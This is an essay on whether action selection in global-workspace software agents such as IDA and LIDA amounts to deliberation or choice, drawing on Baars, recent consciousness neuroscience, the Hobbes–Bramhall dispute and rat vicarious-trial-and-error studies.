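# Does global-workspace action selection in artificial agents amount to deliberation or choice?

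## What a global workspace is and what is being asked of it

A global workspace is a store of limited capacity whose current content is available to all of a system's specialised processes at once. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed it in *A cognitive theory of consciousness* (1988) as an account of what consciousness does in the human mind, and computer scientists later borrowed the design for software. In a program of this kind, called a workspace agent, candidates compete for the workspace, and the program broadcasts the winner's content to every other process. The agent's next action results from what those processes do with it.

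The best-known workspace agent is IDA, the Intelligent Distribution Agent, which Stan Franklin and his group at the University of Memphis built around the year 2000. IDA did the job of a human personnel officer, finding new postings for US sailors at the end of a tour of duty and negotiating with them in ordinary language. Franklin says in *"Conscious" Software Agents* that its architecture allows IDA to "deliberate much as we humans do" and to make voluntary choices. Critics answer that IDA only compares changing numbers and runs a piece of code when one of them comes out highest. They compare it to a coin-sorting machine, which nobody credits with a decision even though it sends each coin down one slot rather than another.

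The two sides disagree about what deliberation and choice require, and about whether a competition followed by a broadcast meets those requirements. They could disagree about this even if they agreed about every line of IDA's code.

### From competition to broadcast

Suppose somebody is reading a novel in the living room while a pan burns in the kitchen. On Baars's theory, specialised processes do most of the work in the reader's mind, in parallel and outside awareness. One identifies smells, another follows the sentence on the page, and others keep the body upright.

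Together these processes produce far more content than the workspace can hold, so their outputs compete to enter it. An output competes more strongly when its activation is higher, and activation rises when several processes support the same content. Processes that compete together this way form a coalition. A faint smell of burning may lose to the novel on its own but win once hearing adds a hiss from the kitchen. Attention also raises activation, though a sufficiently important signal can enter the workspace while attention is elsewhere.

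*A Case for AI Consciousness* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2024) illustrates the competition with binocular rivalry. When an experimenter shows a different picture to each eye, people see the two pictures alternately rather than a blend. The paper also points out a condition of Baars's that summaries often omit. High activation is not enough to keep a content in the workspace, because the processes that receive the broadcast must also send positive signals back. This requirement is meant to explain why people stop noticing something once they are used to it.

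Once the smell of burning has won, the workspace broadcasts it to all the other processes, and those that can use it are recruited to respond. Memory supplies the pan left on the stove, the motor system prepares to stand up, and speech gets a warning ready. The process that detected the smell needs no information about which others can help and no separate connection to each. The recruited processes' outputs can then compete for the workspace. Baars and Franklin, in *How conscious experience and working memory interact* (2003), conjecture that a full round takes a person at least 200 milliseconds, and that rounds overlap, so that as many as twenty could run in a second. However, only one content can be broadcast at a time, so conscious thought is serial even though most of the processing behind it is parallel.

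Unconscious goals and expectations, which Baars calls contexts, influence what gets broadcast. For example, a reader waiting for a cake to bake will notice the smell sooner. The broadcast also drives action. Baars adopted William James's ideomotor theory, in which the idea of an action leads to the action unless a conflicting idea blocks it. In workspace terms, a conscious goal starts recruiting the processes that would carry it out, and a conflicting conscious goal can stop them.

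In a 2011 preface, Baars complained that many discussions of global workspace theory deal with "only one-fifth of the theory". He had proposed that there may be five necessary conditions for a conscious event, but readers widely credit him with just one. The others include two from his chapter titles, that conscious contents are internally consistent and that they are informative, meaning they demand some adaptation from the system. A program could therefore broadcast information and still lack much of what Baars described.

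### What counts as an agent

Action selection is whatever process determines which of its possible actions an agent performs next. Franklin (1997) says in *Autonomous Agents as Embodied AI* that the overriding task of minds is "to produce the next action". He and Art Graesser define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it, and acts on it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", in a way that affects what it senses later. An artificial agent is one that people have built.

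The definition is broad enough to include a thermostat, which senses one variable, the temperature, and acts on it. Its agenda is a single drive that its makers wired in. A program that prints payroll checks does not qualify, because it is an instrument through which the user acts. Franklin also writes that every agent needs a mechanism for "choosing among its possible actions", but if that use of the word settled whether agents make choices, the answer would be yes even for thermostats.

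In a later essay, *IDA on Will*, Franklin distinguishes ordinary action selection, in which a broadcast triggers an unconscious process that picks the behaviour, from voluntary action selection, in which a proposal to act enters the workspace and other processes can object before anything happens. The voluntary kind is the one he compares with human decision, so anyone arguing that IDA is merely a complicated thermostat has to account for these proposals and objections as well as the broadcast.

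### Four questions

People who ask whether a workspace agent "really decides" may be asking whether it deliberates, which means considering options and the reasons for and against them in order to settle what to do. They may be asking whether it chooses, which means selecting an option for a reason that favours it. Or they may be asking whether its choice is free, or whether the agent is conscious. Some terms need defining before the last two questions can be discussed.

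Philosophers disagree about whether freedom can coexist with determinism, the thesis that prior causes fix everything that happens. Compatibilists think it can, provided an action comes from the agent in the right way, for instance from its own reasons and without compulsion. Incompatibilists deny this. Among them, libertarians (the name has no political sense here) believe that people sometimes act freely and conclude that determinism is false, while hard determinists accept determinism and conclude that nobody acts freely. Some sceptics add that chance would not help either, since an action that merely happens to an agent is no more the agent's own than one that prior causes fix.

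"Conscious" is also ambiguous. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini follow the philosopher Ned Block in separating two senses. A state is access conscious to the extent that it is available for reasoning and for guiding speech and action. It is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. Workspace theory fits access consciousness almost by definition, because broadcasting information makes it available. Researchers disagree about whether the theory also explains experience. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini read it as a theory of both, and Baars and Franklin hypothesise that the broadcast corresponds to phenomenal consciousness. The review *Illuminating consciousness* classes the neuroscientific version as primarily a theory of access, less directly concerned with why availability should feel like anything.

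The four questions can get different answers even about one person on one short walk. A commuter's station has two exits. On her first day she stops to compare them. The north exit is nearer to her office, but the south exit opens on a covered arcade and it is raining, so she goes south. She has deliberated and chosen, and she was aware of doing so. A year later, on another wet morning, she leaves by the south exit again, absorbed in a phone call. She does not deliberate. Arguably she still chooses, since she goes south for a reason she would give if asked, and she would go north if a barrier blocked the arcade. She is awake but not aware of the exits. If the staff have also locked the north exit without her knowing, she does not leave freely in the sense that requires a real alternative, but she does in the sense that requires only acting on her own reasons with nobody forcing her.

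Franklin holds that IDA deliberates and makes voluntary choices. In *IDA on Will* he writes that the model "in no way supports" a will that escapes causation, and he follows the philosopher Aaron Sloman in distinguishing will from free will. He thinks people make choices "even if they are deterministic". He calls IDA "conscious", in quotation marks, in the sense that it implements Baars's theory. He leaves open whether it is sentient, asking how anyone would support or deny the claim.

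Franklin claims that IDA makes voluntary choices but leaves open whether it is sentient. He also cites with approval Baars's view that voluntary choice is the same thing as conscious choice. If "conscious" there means access conscious, IDA may well qualify. But if it means phenomenally conscious, Franklin cannot claim voluntary choice for IDA without also claiming that it is sentient.

### How the theory stands as an account of people

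The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux turned Baars's proposal into a claim about the brain, the global neuronal workspace theory. Its central idea is ignition, in which one content suddenly comes to dominate a widespread network and suppresses its competitors. The prefrontal cortex is especially important in this network. According to integrated information theory, a leading rival, consciousness is a network's capacity to influence itself and is found mainly at the back of the cortex.

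*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) tested the two theories against predictions and pass marks that proponents of both had agreed in advance. The researchers showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds while measuring brain activity with scanners, with magnetic sensors outside the head and, in epilepsy patients, with electrodes inside it. If the workspace theory is right, prefrontal activity should carry information about what a person saw. It should also rise briefly when a picture appears and again when it vanishes, because the workspace has to update both times. Finally, the prefrontal cortex should briefly synchronise with the visual areas that specialise in the kind of thing shown.

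The results were mixed. A classifier distinguished faces from objects with about 70% accuracy using data from the prefrontal electrodes, and with more than 95% accuracy using data from electrodes further back. The prefrontal data did not reveal which way a face was turned, although the participants plainly saw that. The predicted response at the end of a picture was also missing. In the main analysis, none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted response at both the start and the end. Synchrony did not appear on the measure agreed beforehand, but it did appear, in the predicted time window, on an exploratory measure. Integrated information theory did no better, because the sustained synchrony it required at the back of the brain was absent.

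A reply in the theory's defence, *GNW theoretical framework and the 'Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace'*, counts the flare at the start of a picture as a confirmed prediction. It objects that every picture was clearly visible, so the experiment could not test the theory's most central claim, which concerns the contrast between conscious and unconscious processing. This does limit what the study can show, but it does not explain the missing second flare. People notice when a picture gives way to a blank screen, and Ferrante and colleagues found responses to that change in visual areas with the same methods.

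Results from 2026 have made some of the theory's brain signatures look less secure. One is the P3b, a late electrical wave that *Consciousness in the Brain*, a review of current theories, links to ignition. In *Two stages of processing for visual awareness*, Pitts, Belonosov and colleagues (2026) had people play a video game while faces and objects occasionally appeared in the background. When the game paused and asked what they had seen, the P3b appeared, but only 300 to 500 milliseconds after the question. In trials without a question, the researchers found no evidence of it, even when a classifier indicated that the person had seen the picture, so the wave seems to be tied to reporting. A different late signal, at roughly 320 to 550 milliseconds, still appeared without a question. The finding therefore counts against one marker of ignition more than against the idea of a late stage.

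The Transmitter's *Cortical activity toggles between seen, unseen images* (2026) reports on binocular rivalry in macaques and people. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex and the inferotemporal cortex, a visual area, reportedly alternate between representing the perceived image and the suppressed one about every 60 milliseconds, while perception stays steady. If so, prefrontal activity representing an image cannot be enough for seeing it. A defender of the workspace theory can answer that it has always required ignition and broadcast, not just representation in the right region.

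Some researchers have lost patience with this kind of answer. Highfield (2026), in *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?*, reports the argument of the neuroscientists Adrian Owen and Melvyn Goodale that such theories are too flexible to be refuted, because negative findings are reinterpreted as "implementation problems". Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026), in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, attribute the problem to the measurements, because several theories make the same predictions about the same brain areas and a failed prediction counts against all of them without distinguishing between them. Workspace theory remains a serious contender in late 2026, though its general account of competition and broadcast has held up better than its claims about where and when these happen in the brain.

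### What the verdict on brains settles about agents

IDA has no prefrontal cortex, but that does not affect whether it deliberates or chooses. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the theory's proposed biology because its computational core is difficult to test directly, and that theorists could change the biology and keep the core. That flexibility is a weakness in a theory of the human brain, as Owen and Goodale complain, but only the core applies to a workspace agent. The agent's designers built in the competition and the broadcast, so one can ask whether the result meets a definition of deliberation even if human brains work differently.

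One of Franklin's arguments depends on how the human brain works. He says that IDA deliberates *as humans do*, which is appealing partly because, if people deliberate by means of a workspace, a program with the same mechanism can be said to deliberate too. If the theory is false of people, this argument fails, and the claim that IDA deliberates needs separate support. Even if the theory is true, the competition alone is not enough to count as deliberation. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige point out that the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain, resolve competition between possible movements by releasing one and inhibiting the rest, and that this can happen without conscious access. Anything special about a workspace agent must therefore come from what the broadcast makes possible.

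It is also not obvious that IDA has a workspace in the full sense. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that agents built on language models come close to having one. But they object that designers in Franklin's tradition seldom state the theory's necessary and sufficient conditions for consciousness, which makes it hard to check whether their programs meet them.

The question about consciousness depends far more on the science. Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default?*, discusses a recent article in *Nature* by Anil Seth, Ned Block and Giulio Tononi, who conclude that silicon-based AI is unlikely to be or become conscious, however intelligent it is. Fleming disputes their sharp line between intelligence and consciousness. But on their view, intelligence covers anything that consists in "performing functions", so if deliberating is a function, a machine without experience could still do it.

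## How IDA and LIDA select an action

Franklin's claim that IDA deliberates and chooses concerns what the program does between receiving a sailor's e-mail and answering it. Much of this is ordinary software, such as database queries and weighted sums. The part that Franklin compares with human choice follows James's ideomotor theory. IDA's successor, LIDA (the L stands for "Learning"), keeps most of the design and adds to it.

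### IDA's job

In the US Navy, people called detailers assign sailors to new posts, a process the Navy calls "distribution". Franklin (2003), in *An Autonomous Software Agent for Navy Personnel Work*, counts about 280 of them. Each detailer deals with sailors in a small range of jobs, and IDA's sailors were aircraft technicians. IDA had to read and answer their e-mails, look up their records, search the list of vacant jobs, apply some sixty Navy policies, keep moving costs down and satisfy the sailor as far as possible. A negotiation might take half a dozen messages. If it failed, IDA would assign a job anyway.

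IDA could do all of this except write the final orders. However, Franklin had no real reassignments to report. Two years into the five-year project, the Navy decided it wanted a separate agent for each of its more than 300,000 sailors, and the group finished IDA as a source of technology for that larger system. In the tests Franklin describes, human detailers played the sailors, and he gives no figures for how good IDA's offers were. *A LIDA Cognitive Model Tutorial* (Franklin, Madl and colleagues, 2016) adds that the Navy tested and accepted the program. The argument about choice concerns how IDA arrived at its offers rather than how good they were, and Franklin describes that process in detail.

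### One cycle

IDA consists largely of codelets, small pieces of code that each do one job and run independently of one another. When a sailor writes to ask for a new post, preferably on the West Coast, some codelets respond to surface features of the text and identify the message as one of the few dozen types that IDA can handle. They write her name, social security number, pay grade and preference to IDA's working memory, which Franklin's papers confusingly call the workspace, though it is not the global workspace. The contents of working memory can call up related memories, but most of the program has no access to those contents until they win the competition for the global workspace.

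Each attention codelet monitors working memory for a particular kind of situation, such as a new request with no personnel record beside it. When the codelet detects that situation, its activation rises and it gathers the codelets that carry the relevant information into a coalition. IDA compares coalitions by the average activation of their members, so size alone gives no advantage. It then broadcasts the content of the strongest coalition to every codelet in the system.

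A program also needs a rule for when to hold the competition. LIDA's designers tried four triggers: a single coalition's activation passes a threshold, the coalitions' total activation passes a collective threshold, no new coalition has arrived for a set time, or no broadcast has occurred for a set time. The last is the default, and it ensures that something reaches the workspace even when nothing important is happening.

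Most codelets do nothing with any given broadcast. A few respond by setting up a behaviour stream, a partly ordered series of actions such as those needed to find a sailor's record. They fill in its blanks with details from the broadcast and pass activation to it. A separate mechanism, the behaviour net, then picks one behaviour to run. In this example, the behaviour might query the personnel database and write the result to working memory. Other attention codelets can then detect the result, and a new cycle begins.

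The sailor sees very little of this activity. Wallach, Franklin and Allen (2010), in *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*, note that in almost every cycle IDA selected an internal action, which added to some structure in working memory. IDA took many such steps before sending a single e-mail offering a job.

Franklin calls ordinary action selection, which happens in one cycle, *consciously mediated* to distinguish it from voluntary selection. The behaviour net selects an action after the broadcast and never broadcasts the alternatives. Wallach and his co-authors illustrate the difference with a drive to the airport. Planning the route is a conscious decision. At a junction, the driver consciously reads the name of the cross street and turns left, usually without thinking about the turn. Her awareness of the street name mediates the turn, but she does not consciously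 select it.

### The behaviour net

Franklin took the behaviour net from the computer scientist Pattie Maes, who described it in 1989. Each node in the net is a behaviour with lists of its preconditions, the facts it would make true and the facts it would make false. These lists determine all the links between behaviours.

Suppose one behaviour looks up a sailor's record and another needs that record to search for suitable jobs. A *successor* link passes activation forward from the look-up to the search. A *predecessor* link runs the other way, passing activation from the search back to the look-up, which could supply the missing record. If a third behaviour would erase the record, a *conflictor* link from the search reduces that behaviour's activation.

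Behaviours also get activation from sources other than these links. They keep some from earlier cycles and gain more when they suit the current situation. IDA's built-in drives, which become more or less urgent over time, give activation to every behaviour that would satisfy them. Codelets that respond to a broadcast also add activation.

A behaviour runs if all its preconditions hold, its activation is above a threshold, and no other behaviour that meets these two conditions has higher activation. In LIDA, if no behaviour has run for some time, the threshold gradually falls until one does.

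The backward flow of activation lets the net do part of what a planner does. If IDA has a drive to find the sailor a job, activation reaches the search and then the look-up that the search depends on, so IDA performs the steps in a sensible order. But the net never represents the whole sequence and cannot compare complete sequences, which IDA does elsewhere.

### Building and scoring scenarios

To find a job for a sailor, IDA first discards every vacancy that breaks a hard rule. It then gives each remaining job a fitness score:

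fitness = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each *f* measures how well the job does on one issue or policy, such as moving cost or the rule that sea duty should follow shore duty, and each *w* is the importance of that issue or policy. IDA calculates the sum using the same cycle it uses for everything else, bringing the values into the global workspace one after another and putting the result in working memory.

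Fitness does not account for timing, so IDA checks that separately, starting with the fittest job. It constructs a scenario in which the sailor leaves her post on a certain date, takes leave, perhaps attends a training course, travels and arrives. The *gap* is zero if she would arrive within the period the new post allows, and it grows by one for each month outside that period. If the post is open for June and July, for example, an arrival in September gives a gap of two. When the gap is too large, IDA tries another departure date, and after several failures it may abandon the job. It scores the scenarios on their gaps and on the costs of moving and training.

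Franklin calls this process deliberation, following Sloman, who uses the word for constructing possible courses of action and choosing between them before carrying any out. Whether the process counts as deliberation depends on the definition, but it differs from a single cycle, in which the net selects the next step without representing its consequences. The terminology varies between papers. Franklin treats scenario building and the final selection of a job as separate modules of IDA, while the 2016 tutorial classes the final selection as deliberative too.

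### James's theory and Baars's version

The final selection draws on James's ideomotor theory, which he illustrated in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) with the example of getting out of a warm bed on a cold morning. People can lie there for a long time telling themselves to get up, then suddenly find that they have done so, with no struggle or decision that they can remember. According to James, the idea of getting up was present all along, but thoughts of the cold kept blocking it. When those thoughts lapsed for a moment, the idea produced the movement.

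Baars devoted a chapter of his 1988 book to the theory and restated it in *Why volition is a foundation issue for psychology* (1993). He begins with pairs of actions that look the same but differ in how voluntary they are. Someone who makes a slip of the tongue can repeat it on purpose. With practice, the details of an action become less voluntary even if the movements stay the same. Baars infers that volition is a property of the control system that guides behaviour, not of the visible behaviour. If he is right, whether IDA makes voluntary choices depends on how it produces its e-mails, not on how closely they resemble a detailer's.

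In Baars's version, James's idea becomes a conscious image of a goal. Broadcasting that image activates the unconscious plans and automatic routines that carry out the action. The routines then adjust in response to conscious feedback about whether they succeeded. Consciousness is needed only where the choice is not routine. Franklin, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2007) write in *LIDA* that global workspace theory adopts James's theory "as is". This is true of the central claim, but Baars also adds the broadcast as its mechanism.

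A program needs one more thing, a definite rule for when an idea counts as unopposed. Franklin's solution was to add a clock.

### Proposers, objectors and a timekeeper

Once IDA has at least one workable scenario, several attention codelets can propose jobs to offer. Each has its own weights for issues such as moving cost, priority and the gap. A codelet that gives most weight to moving cost may propose the second job on the list because the move is cheap, even though the sailor would arrive late. A codelet proposes a job by forming a coalition that carries the job and the codelet's identity, and this coalition has to win the competition like any other. It objects to a job in the same way, with a coalition that carries a message against the job.

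When a proposal is broadcast, a timekeeper codelet starts a clock. It marks the job as one to offer only if time runs out before an objection or a rival proposal arrives. The timekeeper never compares the jobs or the codelets' weights, so critics can reasonably ask whether applying its rule counts as making a decision.

Two codelets could go on proposing their favourite jobs in turn for ever. *IDA on Will* describes two safeguards against this. Each time a codelet repeats a proposal, its coalition has less activation and so is less likely to win. The timekeeper also allows less and less time for a reply. Franklin envisaged a supervisory process that would end an overlong exchange as a third safeguard, but according to Wallach and colleagues, nobody had implemented it in LIDA by 2010. If a job draws an objection and there is no rival proposal, IDA can return to building scenarios to look for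 a job without an objection.

Franklin calls this *voluntary* action selection. IDA has no separate machinery for it and handles every proposal, objection and clock setting through its ordinary cycles and behaviour net. Voluntary selection differs from consciously mediated selection in that the broadcast contains a possible action instead of describing a situation. Franklin also uses this sequence to reinterpret Benjamin Libet's experiments on when people become aware of intending to move.

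### Two jobs and two codelets

An invented example shows how fading activation can settle a conflict between codelets. It simplifies the program by setting a codelet's starting activation equal to its score for the job it proposes, and by letting a proposal enter the workspace if its activation reaches a fixed threshold. In the real program, the proposal would have to beat whatever else was competing at the time.

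Two jobs have scores from 0 to 1 on three issues, where higher is better. One codelet gives the most weight to cost, with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 across the issues. The other gives the most weight to arrival, with weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

| | Cost | Priority | Arrival | Cost codelet's score | Arrival codelet's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| Job B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.54 | 0.79 |

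For example, the cost codelet's score for job A is (0.7 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.6) + (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.77. The arrival codelet proposes B first, then the cost codelet proposes A, and they continue to alternate. Each time a codelet repeats its proposal, the activation is 20% lower than the last time.

| Turn | Job proposed | Activation | With a threshold of 0.50 | With a threshold of 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
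| 1 | B | 0.790 | Enters | Enters |
| 2 | A | 0.770 | Enters | Enters |
| 3 | B | 0.632 | Enters | Enters |
| 4 | A | 0.616 | Enters | Enters |
| 5 | B | 0.506 | Enters | Enters |
| 6 | A | 0.493 | Fails, so IDA offers B | Enters |
| 7 | B | 0.404 | | Fails, so IDA offers A |

With a threshold of 0.50, A's third proposal does not enter, so B's third proposal is still unopposed when the timer expires, and IDA offers B. With a threshold of 0.45 and the same jobs, sailor and weights, A's third proposal enters and B's fourth does not, so IDA offers A.

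The order matters too, since B would have won at both thresholds if A had gone first. Going first is a disadvantage here because B has to answer A's third proposal with its own fourth, after three rounds of fading. The procedure also doesn't reliably find the job with more overall support. A wins when the threshold is 0.45 and B goes first, even though the two codelets' scores add up to 1.33 for B and 1.16 for A.

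Shortening the time limit after each proposal can change the result again. Suppose a reply takes two seconds to enter the workspace, and the timekeeper allows three seconds after the first proposal and 20% less after each later one, giving limits of 3, 2.4 and 1.92 seconds. After B's second proposal, A's codelet needs two seconds to reply but has only 1.92, so IDA offers B at either threshold.

The example exaggerates the role of such details because the two proposals start almost level. With 20% fading, a proposal that starts at least 25% higher than its rival wins regardless of the order and the threshold, because it is no weaker than its rival even after one extra round of fading. This ignores impatience and assumes that the threshold is low enough for the stronger proposal to enter at all. In the example, B would need to start at about 0.97 to have such a lead. The arbitrary settings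 therefore determine the winner when the proposals start close together, and otherwise the weights and the jobs' scores do.

### What LIDA changed

IDA could not learn, and its programmers wrote all its codelets and behaviours by hand. LIDA stores possible actions as *schemes*. A scheme contains an action, the context in which to perform it, the expected result, and an estimate of how likely the action is to produce that result there. When a broadcast overlaps with a scheme's context, a copy of the scheme enters the behaviour net as a behaviour. After the net selects a behaviour, a new codelet monitors the result. A good result raises the scheme's estimate and a bad one lowers it, so LIDA's experience affects which actions it selects later.

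Franklin and colleagues also replaced IDA's drives with feelings and emotions. A feeling in LIDA is an item in perceptual memory, such as thirst or fear, with a positive or negative value and a strength. When it is part of a broadcast, it adds activation to the schemes whose contexts include it, which makes their actions more likely to be selected. The word "feeling" is not meant to imply experience, and the 2016 tutorial by Franklin and colleagues says that the model includes no claims about phenomenal consciousness.

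Voluntary selection gained a new participant, the supporter, which James's account had suggested. In the tutorial's example, a thirsty agent has the idea of drinking a beer. The idea activates schemes for getting a beer and a scheme for deliberating, which all compete in the behaviour net. If a beer scheme wins, the agent gets a beer without further thought. If the deliberation scheme wins, a timer starts. The timer stops when an objector objects that it is too early for beer, and starts again when a supporter replies that it is not that early. Another proposer may then suggest water, which gets its own timer.

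The behaviour net therefore determines whether the agent deliberates. Wallach et al. expect deliberation mainly in situations that seem new, because the agent has not yet learned a scheme that handles them in a single cycle.

In LIDA, an objection can come from a remembered rule. Suppose somebody is tempted to copy expensive software from work onto a computer at home. The proposal to copy it calls up the rule against stealing, because memory links copying with stealing. An objector codelet then forms a coalition whose content is that copying the software would be stealing, and if that coalition wins, the timer stops. With enough repetition, LIDA can learn a more specific rule against copying unlicensed software and associate it with negative feelings. That rule can then suppress the proposal before it reaches the global workspace, without another explicit exchange of proposal and objection.

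Support affects the outcome partly by keeping a proposal in the workspace longer, so that more of the timer runs down. As a deadline approaches, the attention codelet that tracks it gains activation and shortens the timer further. Wallach and colleagues accept that LIDA may then act before it has answered every objection, and they point out that moral deliberation in people seldom removes every objection either.

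When time runs out in IDA, the timekeeper marks the job. In LIDA, the successful proposal must still be selected in the behaviour net. It enters with high activation and is normally selected, but an emergency can displace it. A LIDA agent, like a person, could therefore decide on something and fail to do it. According to the tutorial, a volitional decision also creates an *intention codelet*, which keeps bringing forward information that could help the agent reach its new goal.

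The tutorial lists four ways in which a LIDA agent can select an action:

- **Consciously mediated selection** takes place within a cycle or two and uses the content of a broadcast.
- **Volitional decision making** extends over many cycles and uses proposers, objectors, supporters and timers.
- **Alarms** bypass the broadcast, as when a driver brakes before becoming aware of the car that has swerved in front of her.
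- **Automatised selection** lets each action call up the next, as in walking along an empty pavement.

Only the first two depend on the global workspace for the selection itself, and only volitional decision making puts the proposed action into the workspace. So even for an agent with a complete LIDA architecture, the claim that it makes voluntary choices would apply to only a small part of what it does.

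No such agent existed in 2016. According to the tutorial, the group had fully implemented the global workspace and the behaviour net, but not volitional decision making, alarms or automatised selection. Most of the LIDA agents in the tutorial reproduce laboratory findings about fast reactions. One pressed a button when a light turned green, with an average cycle of 283 milliseconds, although its designers had set the length of each phase from neuroscientific data. Another responded to a target in 360 milliseconds when a cue had appeared on the same side of the screen and in 380 when the cue had been on the other side, much as people do. These experiments give some support to LIDA as a model of attention, but they do not test the exchange between proposers and objectors. Franklin's evidence of a program that ran that exchange comes from IDA.

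## What counts as deliberation

Sloman's sense of "deliberation", which Franklin adopted for IDA, is one of several. Thomas Hobbes thought that a horse hesitating on the road deliberates, while many philosophers today reserve the word for agents that weigh reasons. Whether a workspace agent deliberates depends partly on which of these accounts is right and partly on details of the agent beyond its having a workspace.

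### Hobbes and Bramhall

Hobbes and the bishop John Bramhall disagreed about what deliberation is as part of a longer dispute about freedom. Both were royalist exiles from the English civil war. They argued in 1645 at the Marquess of Newcastle's house in Paris, then sent him their views in writing. Gonville & Caius College's *Philosophy in exile* reports that a friend of a friend printed Hobbes's side in 1654 without his permission. Hobbes and Bramhall then answered each other paragraph by paragraph.

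In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes describes deliberation as an "alternate succession of appetites, aversions, hopes and fears". The prospect of some good draws a person towards an action, the prospect of some harm drives her back, and this continues until she acts or the chance has gone. The will, for Hobbes, is the last appetite or aversion in the series, the one that leads directly to acting or not acting. He holds that "beasts also deliberate", because other animals go through the same alternation. Arguing against Bramhall, he gave the example of a horse that backs away from a strange figure on the road and then comes forward again to avoid the spur.

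Hobbes's definition of deliberation comes close to describing IDA if coalitions take the place of appetites. Proposals and objections follow one another through the workspace, and IDA offers whichever job is still unopposed when the timer expires. Someone who accepts the definition has little reason to deny that IDA deliberates.

Bramhall denied that the horse deliberates. He defined deliberation as an inquiry, made by reason, into which of several means are fit for reaching some end. The horse, he said, is merely afraid, and usually of one thing. If it deliberated, it would represent and compare the dangers of going on and of staying, then take the lesser evil. It would even consider whether to run a small risk rather than fail in its duty to the master who feeds it. Bramhall also accused Hobbes of confusing wavering with willing, which he likened to confusing a compass needle's swinging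 with its coming to rest.

Bramhall's example of the needle also suggests a broader objection than Bramhall's own. The needle swings between directions before settling on one, but nobody thinks it considers them. Deliberation must therefore involve more than alternating between options and then stopping.

Hobbes replied that Bramhall's definition is circular. The reasoning a person does in deliberating is the deliberation itself, so Bramhall had defined deliberation as an inquiry made by deliberation. Hobbes also denied that people survey all the means together, and said that they imagine and consider them one at a time. Language lets people calculate with general terms, which animals cannot do, but he thought that people and animals deliberate in the same way.

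Hobbes also had an answer to the needle. He held that to consider an action is to imagine its good and bad consequences. Appetite and fear alternate because the imagined consequences do, and a needle doesn't imagine any. So both men thought that deliberation involves considering what would follow from an action, but they disagreed about whether it needs anything more, such as a judge. Hobbes compared the last thought before an action to the last feather that breaks a horse's back. Bramhall objected that a judgment is the verdict of whoever does the weighing, not one of the weights. Hobbes thought there was no judge separate from the weighing, and that a person's will is simply its outcome.

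Bramhall mentioned a man who deliberates about playing tennis without knowing that the court is locked. Hobbes likewise says in *Leviathan* that people can deliberate about impossible things if they think them possible. Deliberation therefore needs options that the agent treats as open, whether or not they are. So a program whose code and inputs allow only one result could still deliberate about several.

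### Simulating what would happen

Cognitive scientists have tried to observe imagined consequences directly, mostly in rats. They commonly describe deliberation as a slow search through possible future states for the best one. *Satisfaction conditions in anticipatory mechanisms* divides each look ahead into two steps. The animal first predicts the outcome of an action using a forward model, which is stored knowledge of which actions lead to which outcomes. It then evaluates that outcome in light of its current motivation, so a predicted meal is worth more to a hungry rat than to a full one. A habit involves neither step, because the situation triggers the action directly.

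Rats at a junction in a maze sometimes stop and turn their heads from one path to another. Psychologists call this vicarious trial and error, on the theory that the rat is mentally trying out the options. The behaviour appears where deliberation would be useful. According to *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?*, animals do it early in learning, when the outcomes differ only slightly, and when the rewards have changed, and they stop once a simple rule such as "turn left at this cue" is enough. Bett, Allison and colleagues (2012), in *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making*, moved the reward around a maze and found that rats with an intact hippocampus, a brain area involved in memory and navigation, did it more before they had located the reward than afterwards. Damage to the hippocampus made the rats' choices less accurate. In *Vicarious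 Trial-and-Error Is Enhanced During Deliberation in Human Virtual Navigation*, human volunteers moving through a virtual world likewise paused longer and turned farther when an offer was close to the limit of what they would accept.

Pausing alone is weak evidence of deliberation. *Hippocampus supports multi-task reinforcement learning under partial observability* reports that artificial agents also linger at the junction of a simulated maze, although they only select the action with the highest learned value, without simulating anything. *Rhythmic modulation of dorsal hippocampus across distinct behavioral timescales during spatial set-shifting* refers to non-deliberative head-turning in rats.

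The better evidence seemed to come from inside the brain. The hippocampus contains place cells, each of which fires when a rat is in a particular place. As the rat runs, these cells also fire in rapid sequences that represent the path ahead of it, about eight times a second. Near a fork, the sequences represent one arm and then the other. This looks very much like a rat imagining each option in turn, which would fit Hobbes's account of deliberation well.

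Vollan, Gardner and colleagues (2025), in *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space*, found the same alternation in recordings from 16 rats foraging in an open arena with no fork. The sweeps pointed about 24 degrees to the left and right of the animal's head, usually in strict alternation. They extended into places that the rat had never visited and could not reach, and they continued during REM sleep. Vollan and colleagues interpret them as a general way of sampling the surroundings. The entorhinal cortex supplies much of the hippocampus's input, and its sweeps came about 20 milliseconds earlier, so the hippocampus may simply inherit them.

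In *Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences*, Nakano, Barry and Clopath (2026) then showed how such a reflex could be mistaken for planning. They simulated an animal in a T-shaped maze whose sweeps alternated between 20 degrees left and 20 degrees right, passing through the walls. Because their decoding method could return only places on the track, it made these sweeps look like journeys down the left and right arms. When they reanalysed real recordings from Vollan and colleagues, they found the alternation at the choice point, but also on return runs and at corners where the rat could go only one way. They also note that in an earlier experiment the sweeps did not predict which arm the rat would take.

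These results count against treating the sweeps as deliberation in themselves. An agent can represent one option and then another without deliberating, if the representations make no difference to what it does. *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error* (Pezzulo, Cartoni and colleagues, 2016) gives an account in which forward sweeps appear early in learning and vanish as the choice becomes a habit, and the results make that account harder to accept. They do not show that rats never deliberate, since a routine look to either side could still supply the options that some other process evaluates.

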